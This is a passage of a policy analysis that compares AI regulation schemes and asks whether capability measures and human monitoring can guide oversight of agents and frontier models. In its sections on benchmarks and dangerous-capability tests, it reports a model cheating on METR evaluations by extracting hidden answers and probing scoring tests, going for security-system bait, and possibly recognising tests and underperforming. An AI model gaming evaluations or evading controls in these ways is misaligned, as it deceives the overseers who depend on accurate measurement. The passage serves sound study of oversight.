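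A Chinese lender would leave the same gap if it took "high-risk operation" to mean an operation that moves money. TC260's ethics guideline, which is also voluntary, could give the lender a reason to look beyond those operations because it covers automated decision-making, according to SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026).

### A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP

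Now suppose the developer of the agent's underlying model trains a successor using 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations. The developer has annual revenue of $3 billion and offers its models in all five places.

| Scheme | Who watches? | At what point? | Who checks? | What happens on failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Framework 3.0 | Text: technical monitoring and risk warnings. Company: who does the work. | Text: at every stage, from design to retirement. Company: how closely at each stage. | The company, a third party and regulators' spot checks, as with the loan agent. | Text: emergency response, no penalty. Rules on filing models may apply. |
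| Singapore, agent framework | Nothing specific until somebody deploys an agent that uses the model. | As before. | As before. | As before. |
| Australia, guidance | Text: people can step in when new capabilities emerge. Company: which people. | Text: testing grows with capability. Company: which tests, and when. | Text: an independent review of the tests. Company: an insider or an outsider. | Text: for example, pause the system or restrict its tools. No penalty. |
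| EU act | Company: the act requires nobody to watch the model in customers' use. | Text: notice to the Commission within two weeks, evaluation, incident reports. Company: the safeguards at each level of risk. | Text: the Commission, which can demand documents and test the model itself. | Text: orders to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines reach €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. |
| California SB 53 | Company: whoever its safety plan names. | Text: a summary of risk assessments by the day of release. Company: the capability thresholds. | Text: the plan covers outside assessors, but no audit is compulsory. Company: how far it uses them. | Text: a report within 15 days of discovering a critical incident. Up to $1 million per violation. |

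The guidelines offer less here. Singapore's was written for organisations that deploy agents, and a developer could follow Australia's while having its own staff review its tests. The two laws also leave monitoring to the developer. The last two columns show what the laws add, which differs greatly between them. The EU's maximum fine for this developer would be about $90 million. California's maximum for one violation is about 0.03 percent of the developer's annual revenue, although fines for several violations would add up.

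### Speed, small firms and room to learn

Li Yangchun, of the Chinese academy that helped to draft the framework, argues in 央广网's report that continuous improvement keeps it in step with the technology. TC260's record supports him. The official announcement of version 2.0, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, gave a year of rapid advances as the reason for the revision. A year later, version 3.0 added an appendix on agents. The EU, by contrast, adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027, by which time TC260, at its present pace, will have published a fourth version.

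However, legislatures can sometimes move quickly. California's law took effect three months after the governor signed it. New York amended its act about three months after it was signed, before any of its duties took effect, although the amendment also lowered the fines.

Frequent revision also doesn't settle the hardest questions. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in version 2.0 of the framework about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. A committee can add a concern to a yearly text much faster than anyone can find a safeguard for it. The framework's grading scale kept its five levels and three factors from 2025 to 2026. The detail is coming through a slower document, TC260's draft standard on grading AI applications, which was issued for comment on 15 July 2026, as Mok (2026) records in *Security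 Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*.

According to China Briefing, the draft grades an application by the probability and severity of harm, and the strictest applicable level prevails. A company therefore could not average a serious danger down to a lower level. But the framework uses three factors rather than these two, so a company that followed both texts would have to reconcile them.

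Yearly revision suits a list of dangers, which goes out of date, but it matters less for basic duties. Keeping a record of what an agent did and giving someone the authority to stop it made sense in 2024 and will still make sense in 2028. The EU tried to separate the two by leaving technical detail to standards bodies, but most of those standards were still unfinished in May 2026, so this arrangement can also stall.

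The argument about small firms is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on them. Popescu (2026), in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*, lists the requirements that come with a high-risk classification: risk management, documentation, human oversight, monitoring and governance. If the paperwork cost a lender 100,000 euros a year, to use an illustrative figure, a lender making 5,000 loans a year would pay 20 euros per loan, while one making 500,000 would pay 20 cents. A non-binding guideline lets the small lender start with the parts it can afford.

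Lawmakers can reduce this burden while keeping the law. The three American frontier laws exempt smaller developers from most duties, and the EU lowers its maximum fines for small firms. Taiwan's digital ministry has issued a framework under the island's AI Basic Act to help other ministries assess AI risks. It suggests that those ministries help industries write their own guidelines and consider a single advice desk for small companies, according to *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

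A guideline can be expensive too, if every company has to write its own grading scale. A lender with twelve employees and no lawyer might well prefer a short rule. South Korea's evidence on the burden of a binding law is hard to interpret. OhmyNews reports only about ten requests for the government to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, which could mean that few companies find the law troublesome or that few have looked at it.

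Exempting small companies also makes much more sense for frontier models than for lending decisions. Small companies rarely train frontier models, so a revenue threshold exempts few dangerous ones. But wrongly refusing a loan harms the applicant just as much when the lender is small.

TC260's first principle is room to learn. It calls for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product under a regulator's supervision, with tolerance for mistakes and time to correct them. (These differ from the sealed computing environments, also called sandboxes, in which developers test models.) OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 adds entry criteria for each field and conditions under which a participant is exempt from liability. The exemption would attract a lender with an untried agent. But a company needs one only if some law makes it liable, so sandboxes support the case for a law with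 exceptions more than the case for no law. The EU's act also provides for sandboxes.

Officials and companies also need to hear about failures to learn from them. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance tells 央广网 that industry bodies can collect cases and circulate incident notices. This would work for an attack that everyone wants to stop. But a lender whose agent had wrongly refused 3,000 people would have much less reason to report it voluntarily, so a legal duty to report is more useful in such cases than a request.

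### Equal terms, evidence and remedies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal for federal rules, argues for binding law. It compares AI with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens, for which "the government defines the hazard" and independent examiners check the safeguards. Companies that conceal known risks face consequences.

The proposal's objection is that a handful of powerful developers now write their own standards. Under the proposal, government agencies would publish a common scale of danger within six months, modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level would require specific safeguards, so developers with equally dangerous models would bear similar costs.

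A lender that follows the guideline by having a person spend eight minutes on each of 400 loan applications needs about seven full-time officers. A competitor that follows it loosely employs none and can offer cheaper loans.

Existing laws do less to even out competition between AI developers than their supporters might hope. In California, each developer writes its own plan, so a developer that promises more safeguards spends more and has more promises it could break. Only a law that sets the level of safeguards would put competitors on equal terms, and to apply it, officials would need a reliable way to rate each model's capability.

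The case for a binding law is much stronger when it comes to gathering evidence. The proposal calls for examiners inside AI companies. It points out that the Pentagon stations its own staff in contractors' factories, while outside researchers usually reach an AI developer only after something has gone wrong. According to Outlook India, Anthropic, an American developer, has also advocated embedded monitors, while China has not proposed them and relies on developers' obligations, standards, security assessments and outside testing. A company can invite an examiner in without a law, so the law matters when a company is unwilling to do so.

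Access doesn't guarantee that an examiner will understand what she sees or stay independent of the people she works beside. The proposal is modeled partly on the supervision of large banks, and American regulators had examiners working inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. An examiner with access may still miss something, but she is better placed than one who has to rely on the company's published summary.

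The refused applicant cannot sue a lender for ignoring a guideline. Under the EU's act, the lender will at least have to tell her that AI was involved. Data protection law in both the EU and China already gives people some rights against important decisions that a machine makes alone. Even a binding AI law may not give her a remedy. Under California's frontier law, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, so anyone harmed by a model would have to rely on other law. According to the American proposal, agreed standards would help here, because courts now face greater uncertainty about who is liable.

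The last argument for law is about commercial pressure. Suppose the frontier developer has two weeks of safety tests left when a competitor releases a stronger model. Under Australia's non-binding guidance, it could release its own model now and finish the tests later, perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing. In California, it would break the law if it skipped a test it had promised in its published plan.

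The penalty may not be enough to change this developer's decision. The developer takes in about $115 million in revenue every two weeks, so a delay that cost it 1 percent of that would exceed the maximum penalty for one violation. It would also have to weigh the embarrassment, which could matter more.

Companies can pressure legislators too. The EU postponed its high-risk duties, New York cut its penalties and South Korea deferred most of its fines. So a legal duty is less durable than it looks, but a legislature has to weaken or delay it in public, with a vote or at least an announcement, while a company can drop a voluntary safeguard without telling anyone.

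### When the loan officer changes the grade

Schemes differ in whether they count human oversight when measuring an AI system's risk. Enterprise AI World's *AI Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* reads Singapore's agent framework to mean that an agent with few tools and tight human oversight is low-risk. South Korea's ministry interprets a binding law similarly, so the difference does not depend on whether the rules are binding. Under the EU's act, credit scoring is high-risk whoever takes the final decision, and the lender must therefore provide human oversight.

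Suppose the lender hires its seven officers and has them approve every decision. Under a scheme that counts them, the agent's grade falls from high to low, and the lender reasonably drops some of the tests and audits that go with a high grade. In the spring, applications double to 800 a day. The lender hires no more officers, so the seven have about four minutes for each file. By summer they are approving whatever the agent recommends.

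The grade is still low because seven people approve every loan. Their role is also the reason there is no longer an audit, which might have shown that they had stopped reading.

Under the EU's act, the agent would stay in the high-risk class throughout. The lender would have to keep its logs and documentation, and an inspector could use them to find the four-minute files. Popescu adds that the Commission's draft guidelines take into account how people make decisions in practice. A borderline tool may be high-risk partly because staff systematically rely on its scores or rankings, even though a person formally decides.

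One drawback of the EU's approach is that it gives up the Korean rule's incentive to hire officers who really decide. The Responsible AI Institute's *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?* also criticises the act for looking at use cases rather than how a system behaves, and for setting no standard levels of autonomy. If the lender let its agent renegotiate overdue debts as well as grant loans, there would be more to watch, but the class would not change. Article 14 partly addresses this criticism by requiring oversight to match the system's autonomy.

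A guideline could avoid the loan officers' trap by requiring two assessments of the agent, one without the officers and one with them. The first would determine the tests, records and audits required, and the second would determine only whether the agent was safe enough to run. The same pair of assessments would remove the circularity in Australia's questions.

### Persuasion first, penalties later

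Responsive regulation is the best-known middle position between pure guidelines and strict law. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set it out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book about business regulation in general. They argue that a regulator should first try to persuade a company and escalate only if the company fails to cooperate. They draw the possible responses as a pyramid, with persuasion at the broad base, where most cases should end, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. If the company corrects its behaviour, the regulator moves back down the pyramid.

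The reasoning comes from game theory. A company and its regulator deal with each other repeatedly, and each can choose whether to cooperate. If the regulator punishes every fault, well-meaning companies learn to hide their mistakes, but if it only persuades, companies with bad intentions will exploit it. A regulator that cooperates first and then matches the company's behavior gives both kinds of company a reason to comply. This works only if the company believes the regulator could impose its most severe penalty, even if it almost never does.

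An inspector checking the loan agent might find that officers spend 20 seconds on each file. She would first show the lender how to test its officers with planted errors. If nothing had changed three months later, she would send a formal warning, followed by a fine and then an order to switch the agent off. A lender that fixed the problem after the first visit would pay almost nothing.

An inspector with only a non-binding guideline to rely on could not move to stronger measures after a first visit. China's compulsory standard for agent safety, which is still being drafted, would add some of those measures. South Korea's rules for high-impact AI already escalate in the right way, since a company first receives an order and is fined only if it ignores it, but the fine is too small to deter companies as a final penalty.

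Taiwan's framework uses risk grading, which differs from responsive enforcement, though a regulator could combine the two. As 聯合新聞網 describes it, ministries can ask a company for information, require approval in advance, or restrict or ban a use that nobody can make safe. The choice depends on the risk of the application, regardless of whether the company has behaved well or badly.

Ayres and Braithwaite also propose enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and the state punishes breaches. California's frontier law is similar but doesn't require the regulator's approval, so a developer there can comply with a weak plan. Under the 1992 proposal, a regulator could send back a plan to scan logs once a week and ask for more.

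The approach suits the lender better than the frontier developer. Most wrong loan decisions are small and the lender can correct many of them, so the regulator has time to visit, issue a warning and visit again. If a model helps somebody make a weapon or escapes its developer's control, the first failure may be too serious to correct. A regulator dealing with such a model would have to start with stricter measures, perhaps by requiring approval before release.

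Even in the lender's case, the inspector can use persuasion only if she knows about the 20 seconds, which she learns from the records. A lender with something to hide will not hand those over just because a guideline recommends it. A government that wants to begin with persuasion therefore still needs at least one binding rule, requiring companies to keep records of their human monitoring and show them to an inspector who asks.

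## Can capability be measured well enough to set the level of monitoring?

No measure of capability now in use is accurate enough to set the level of human monitoring on its own. Officials can use training compute to decide which developers to examine, and tests for dangerous capabilities can justify stricter safeguards at those companies. Benchmark scores and estimates of how long a task a model can complete depend too much on how the tester sets them up. A company that only uses a model will usually learn more by trying it on its own work and counting the mistakes.

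### Training compute

Several laws use a model's training compute as a threshold. A developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model, and an official can check the figure from records of the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. An outsider without those records can only estimate it.

But compute measures the resources used to train a model rather than its capability. If a developer finds a training method that needs half the operations, a model that once took 1.6 × 10^26 operations would take 8 × 10^25. It would then fall below the threshold in California, New York and Illinois while being just as capable.

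METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that tracking compute alone can miss large gains in capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the developer Anthropic. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, a regulator who tracked only compute would have missed nearly half of the year's progress. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to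 explain much of the acceleration.

A model can also use extra computation after training, by working through a problem at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results at six levels of reasoning effort. With the same basic software around it and the same training compute, Astra scored 17.5 percent at the low setting and 62.7 percent at the maximum. The cost of running the test was also a poor guide to performance, since the low setting cost about $38,000 and the maximum about $26,000.

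*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike compute, perplexity would reflect improvements in training methods, but it would still leave out what the model gains from later training and longer reasoning.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ARC-AGI-3, for example, puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize runs the test itself, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's figures.

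They do need to know which harness ARC Prize used. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, gives the model information and stores what it has done so far. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 percent at best. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9 percent with that harness.

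Both scores are correct. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is the better basis for comparing models. The other score is closer to what a customer gets by running Astra with OpenAI's own tools. Comparing a score from one setup with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how widely people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, though only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW had printed the comparison too. OpenAI had already drawn attention to the problem in July, when it wrote about Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

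If a guideline published that summer had recommended live monitoring for any model above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have been far below the threshold in September on one harness and above it on the other. A company that wanted to save on staff could have quoted the lower score. By the following year the threshold might have been useless anyway, because the test can't be used to distinguish between models that all score nearly 100 percent.

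A high score may also be a poor guide to how well a system will do its actual job. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The games also don't include deceptive material such as forged invoices.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR's time horizon tries to express capability in a unit that people understand, which is working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) is called in full, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the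 model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. In a simplified notation, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on a third of four-hour tasks and on 80 percent of half-hour ones.

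The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can safely run alone. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of completing each task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

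The measure's greatest weakness for setting human monitoring is that it uses too low a success rate. An accounts office would not let an assistant pay invoices if half, or even a fifth, of the payments were wrong. It needs to know what the assistant can do correctly at least 99 percent of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort it.

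The published horizons are also imprecise. In January, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in either direction, and reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires a model to read a computer screen. In March, METR (2026) explained a correction that had lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that systematic errors in the human task times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

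So the trend is more reliable than any point on it. Forecasters can work with the trend, but a guideline that sorts models into levels needs reliable figures for individual models. It also needs equal steps on the scale to represent similar gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

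### A model that cheated

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it.

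| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures robust and regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

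Counting the attempts as failures is awkward, because a model that digs a hidden answer out of its test environment has not done the task but has shown a skill that anyone monitoring it would want to know about. METR fell back on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

METR has since published a new set of tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use, and METR's staff found none of the results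 useful. Tasks like these are closer to office work, but people have to mark them, so the scores depend partly on who the markers are.

Naam argues that benchmarks overstate how well models do at work. From the companies' internal records, he calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores, called time horizons, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for faulty or impossible tasks. Some of the gap arises because people who know a project well finish its tasks faster than METR's testers would. A gap of that size would still matter to a deployer who relied on the published horizon.

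### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers also test for specific dangers and grade their models by the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical capability levels for cybersecurity and other fields. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only the goal.

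On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that these flaws were in Astra's training data, so it assembled a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

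A working attack is better evidence than a score because it proves that the model can do something dangerous, whatever scale the tester uses. A failed attempt proves much less, so a low grade deserves less trust than a high one. The model may have lacked the right tools or enough time, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately done worse, as in some of the incidents that TC260 cites. METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and warned that if later models showed fewer signs of misconduct, they might only have learned to hide it.

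The tests are also narrow. Astra's Critical rating tells a hospital nothing about how often Astra misreads a prescription.

Outsiders have difficulty checking the grade a developer gives its own model. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and made the decision, although it said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access. When METR tested Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it asks readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

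Anthropic's threshold for AI research raises a different problem, which is that the range of plausible estimates extends well to either side of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's work enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not reached it. METR's best estimate for October was twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. On a simple reading, AI alone would then raise the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one, just under the threshold of 2.

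*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold. Outsiders can hardly determine whether it has, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

### When nobody can rule it out

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it had proof that the model had reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August, 25 days before the Critical rating, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that level. On that basis, it isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored all its work as an agent, including in training. Automated monitors read the model's written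 reasoning and trigger a security response when something looks dangerous. OpenAI also paused some of its work on the model.

A precautionary rule like this reverses the burden of proof. Strict controls apply unless tests rule out the danger, so doubt leads to more monitoring. Suppose a guideline called for stricter controls on models with a time horizon above 24 hours. The controls would not apply to Sol if officials used METR's usual estimate of 11.3 hours. They would apply if officials required evidence ruling out a horizon above 24 hours, because the interval around the estimate extends to 40 hours.

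The rule makes sense when a missed danger costs far more than an unnecessary precaution. If the extra controls cost $1 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, they are worth having once the chance of that loss exceeds 1 percent, even if no test has established the system's exact capability.

Matching monitoring to capability works less well as capability tests get worse. If testers can't rule out danger for any strong model, all strong models end up in the top level, and the level no longer helps anyone decide which ones to watch most closely. At present, the developer usually decides when the evidence is good enough to rule out a danger, and it also pays for the controls.

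### Levels of autonomy

An agent's level of autonomy, on a scale such as IMDA's, is easier for a deployer to check than anything else discussed here, because the deployer can look at the agent's settings. The manager of the accounts office, for example, knows whether her assistant can pay without the clerk. The OECD's survey participants often disagreed about autonomy, but they were classifying systems from general descriptions.

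A level of autonomy is a poor guide to monitoring if the agent doesn't respect its limits. OpenAI tested this by giving its models very hard hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems as bait. Without its production safeguards, Sol went for the bait in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. A company could give both models identical permissions and still have reason to watch Sol more closely. But OpenAI designed the test after one incident, so Astra's result may not carry over to other situations.

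### What a guideline could adopt, and what a deployer could use

A national guideline could use several of these measures if it gave each a limited job.

| Measure | A reasonable use | A use to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Choosing which developers to ask for test results | Treating a model below the threshold as safe |
| Benchmark scores | Comparing models under identical conditions | Fixing a score that triggers a level of monitoring |
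| Time horizon | Following the trend and deciding when to revise the guideline | Deciding how long an agent may run unwatched |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Setting safeguards at the developer, with a precautionary rule | Setting a customer's everyday checks |
| Level of autonomy | Choosing between approval, live monitoring and later review | Judging how skilled the system is |

The guideline could also ask developers to publish the test conditions for each result, including the harness, the reasoning effort and how cheating was treated. That would make China's "level of intelligence" easier to apply consistently, though the level still wouldn't be a single number. Officials would need staff or contractors who could repeat at least some of the tests. METR usually needs one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, and it doesn't measure every release.

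A deployer without a laboratory can measure how often the system does the company's own work correctly, which is more useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows how to record this by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. An average of the two rates would have misled the managers of both kinds of work about how often the agents succeeded.

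The accounts office could let its assistant propose payments for a few weeks while the clerk prepares them independently, and then compare the results. It should count routine bills, new suppliers and disputed invoices separately. Real invoices are better than invented ones because a model may recognise an artificial test.

The precautionary rule works here too. If the assistant makes no mistakes in 300 comparable payments, the office can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent, because with a true rate of 1 percent, the chance of 300 correct payments is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At 4,000 payments a month, that could still mean up to 40 bad ones. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, the office would need about 3,000 payments without a mistake.

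Such a trial can't test how the system handles a clever fraud that none of the invoices contained, so the payment cap should stay. The result also applies only to the model, tools and permissions that the office tested.

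## Does human monitoring still work as systems become more capable?

Human monitoring becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable, and adding more of the same monitoring does little to help. In a large experiment in 2026, people who reviewed a coding agent's commands one by one approved about six in seven of the dangerous ones. A busy agent takes far more actions than anyone can review, and a very capable one may be able to hide what it is doing from a weaker overseer. Human monitoring still helps if people check fewer actions, choose them by risk and have software monitor the rest.

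### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Psychologists observed automation bias long before anyone built AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with an automated aid cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial and made a decision about each, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap between them because people anchored on the number.

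Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, used such findings to argue against policies that rely on human oversight. He surveyed 41 policy documents on governments' use of algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these documents require. He also concluded that when reviewers don't catch the errors, requiring human review makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the employee who signs off.

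Suppose a welfare office wants to use software that wrongly accuses one family in ten of fraud. The public would probably object if the software cut off benefits by itself. But if a caseworker has to confirm each accusation, the office can say that a person decides, even if she confirms nearly all of them.

Whether the requirement does harm depends on what the office would do without it. If the office would run the software anyway, even a weak reviewer will help some families. If it could get the software approved only by promising a reviewer, the requirement has allowed the use of a system that nobody should be using. Green's remedy addresses the second case by requiring an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification.

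Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism applies to the approvals that China and Singapore recommend for agents' risky operations, but not to a payment cap or a monthly audit.

His claim that people can't do the job may also be too strong for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks similar to their own work, and three other studies of this kind found only weak signs of it. These studies are few, but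 they suggest that a reviewer's knowledge and incentives matter a good deal.

The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people correct an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An accounts office could easily create this problem by giving its clerk one button to approve a payment and a form with six fields to refuse it.

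A designer can also have the AI withhold doubtful advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there. A reviewer may take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

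Coding agents provide the best recent evidence on approvals because they request so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

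An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a person had approved. Human reviewers stopped only six that the check had let through. Adding human review of every command to the automated check would therefore have raised the total blocked to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point in the share of commands blocked.

These numbers have weaknesses. Anthropic sells the agent and published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work, like the online workers in the older experiments. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in the same trial, which matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although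 testers who click quickly may also see the most requests.

Users were much more critical when the agent showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Plans arrive less often than requests to run a command, and users can compare them with what they wanted. This supports IMDA's suggestion that reviewers edit a complicated plan before the agent starts.

Many users skip individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them turned off. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some experienced users have good reason to trust the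 agent, but a company that relies on these approvals for human oversight may have no one checking the agent's actions.

### Two thousand actions and one reviewer

Even an attentive reviewer can check only a limited number of actions in a day. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs one minute to check each, checking them all would take more than 33 hours. One person working eight hours without breaks could check 480 actions, or 24 percent. If she tried to look at all 2,000, she would have about 14 seconds for each.

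Let s be the share of actions she checks, d the chance that she recognises a harmful action when she checks it, and k the number of harmful actions that day. If she picks at random, the chance that she catches at least one is

1 − (1 − s·d)^k

For a single harmful action, this equals s·d. The table uses the detection rates from Anthropic's trial for reviewers who approve by habit and assumes a rate of 90 percent for careful reviewers.

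| Arrangement | s | d | Chance of catching at least one, if k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads 480 actions carefully | 0.24 | 0.90 | 22% | 70% | 91% |
| One person reads 480 actions by habit | 0.24 | 0.136 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| Five people approve all 2,000 by habit | 1 | 0.136 | 14% | 52% | 77% |
| Five people approve all 2,000, each after a long session | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 40% |

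One careful reader does better than five people who approve requests by habit, at a fifth of the wages. To do so, she needs to recognise more than 57 percent of the harmful actions she reads, not 90 percent. A guideline that requires more approvals when risk is higher could therefore make a company less safe, if the extra requests lead careful readers to approve by habit.

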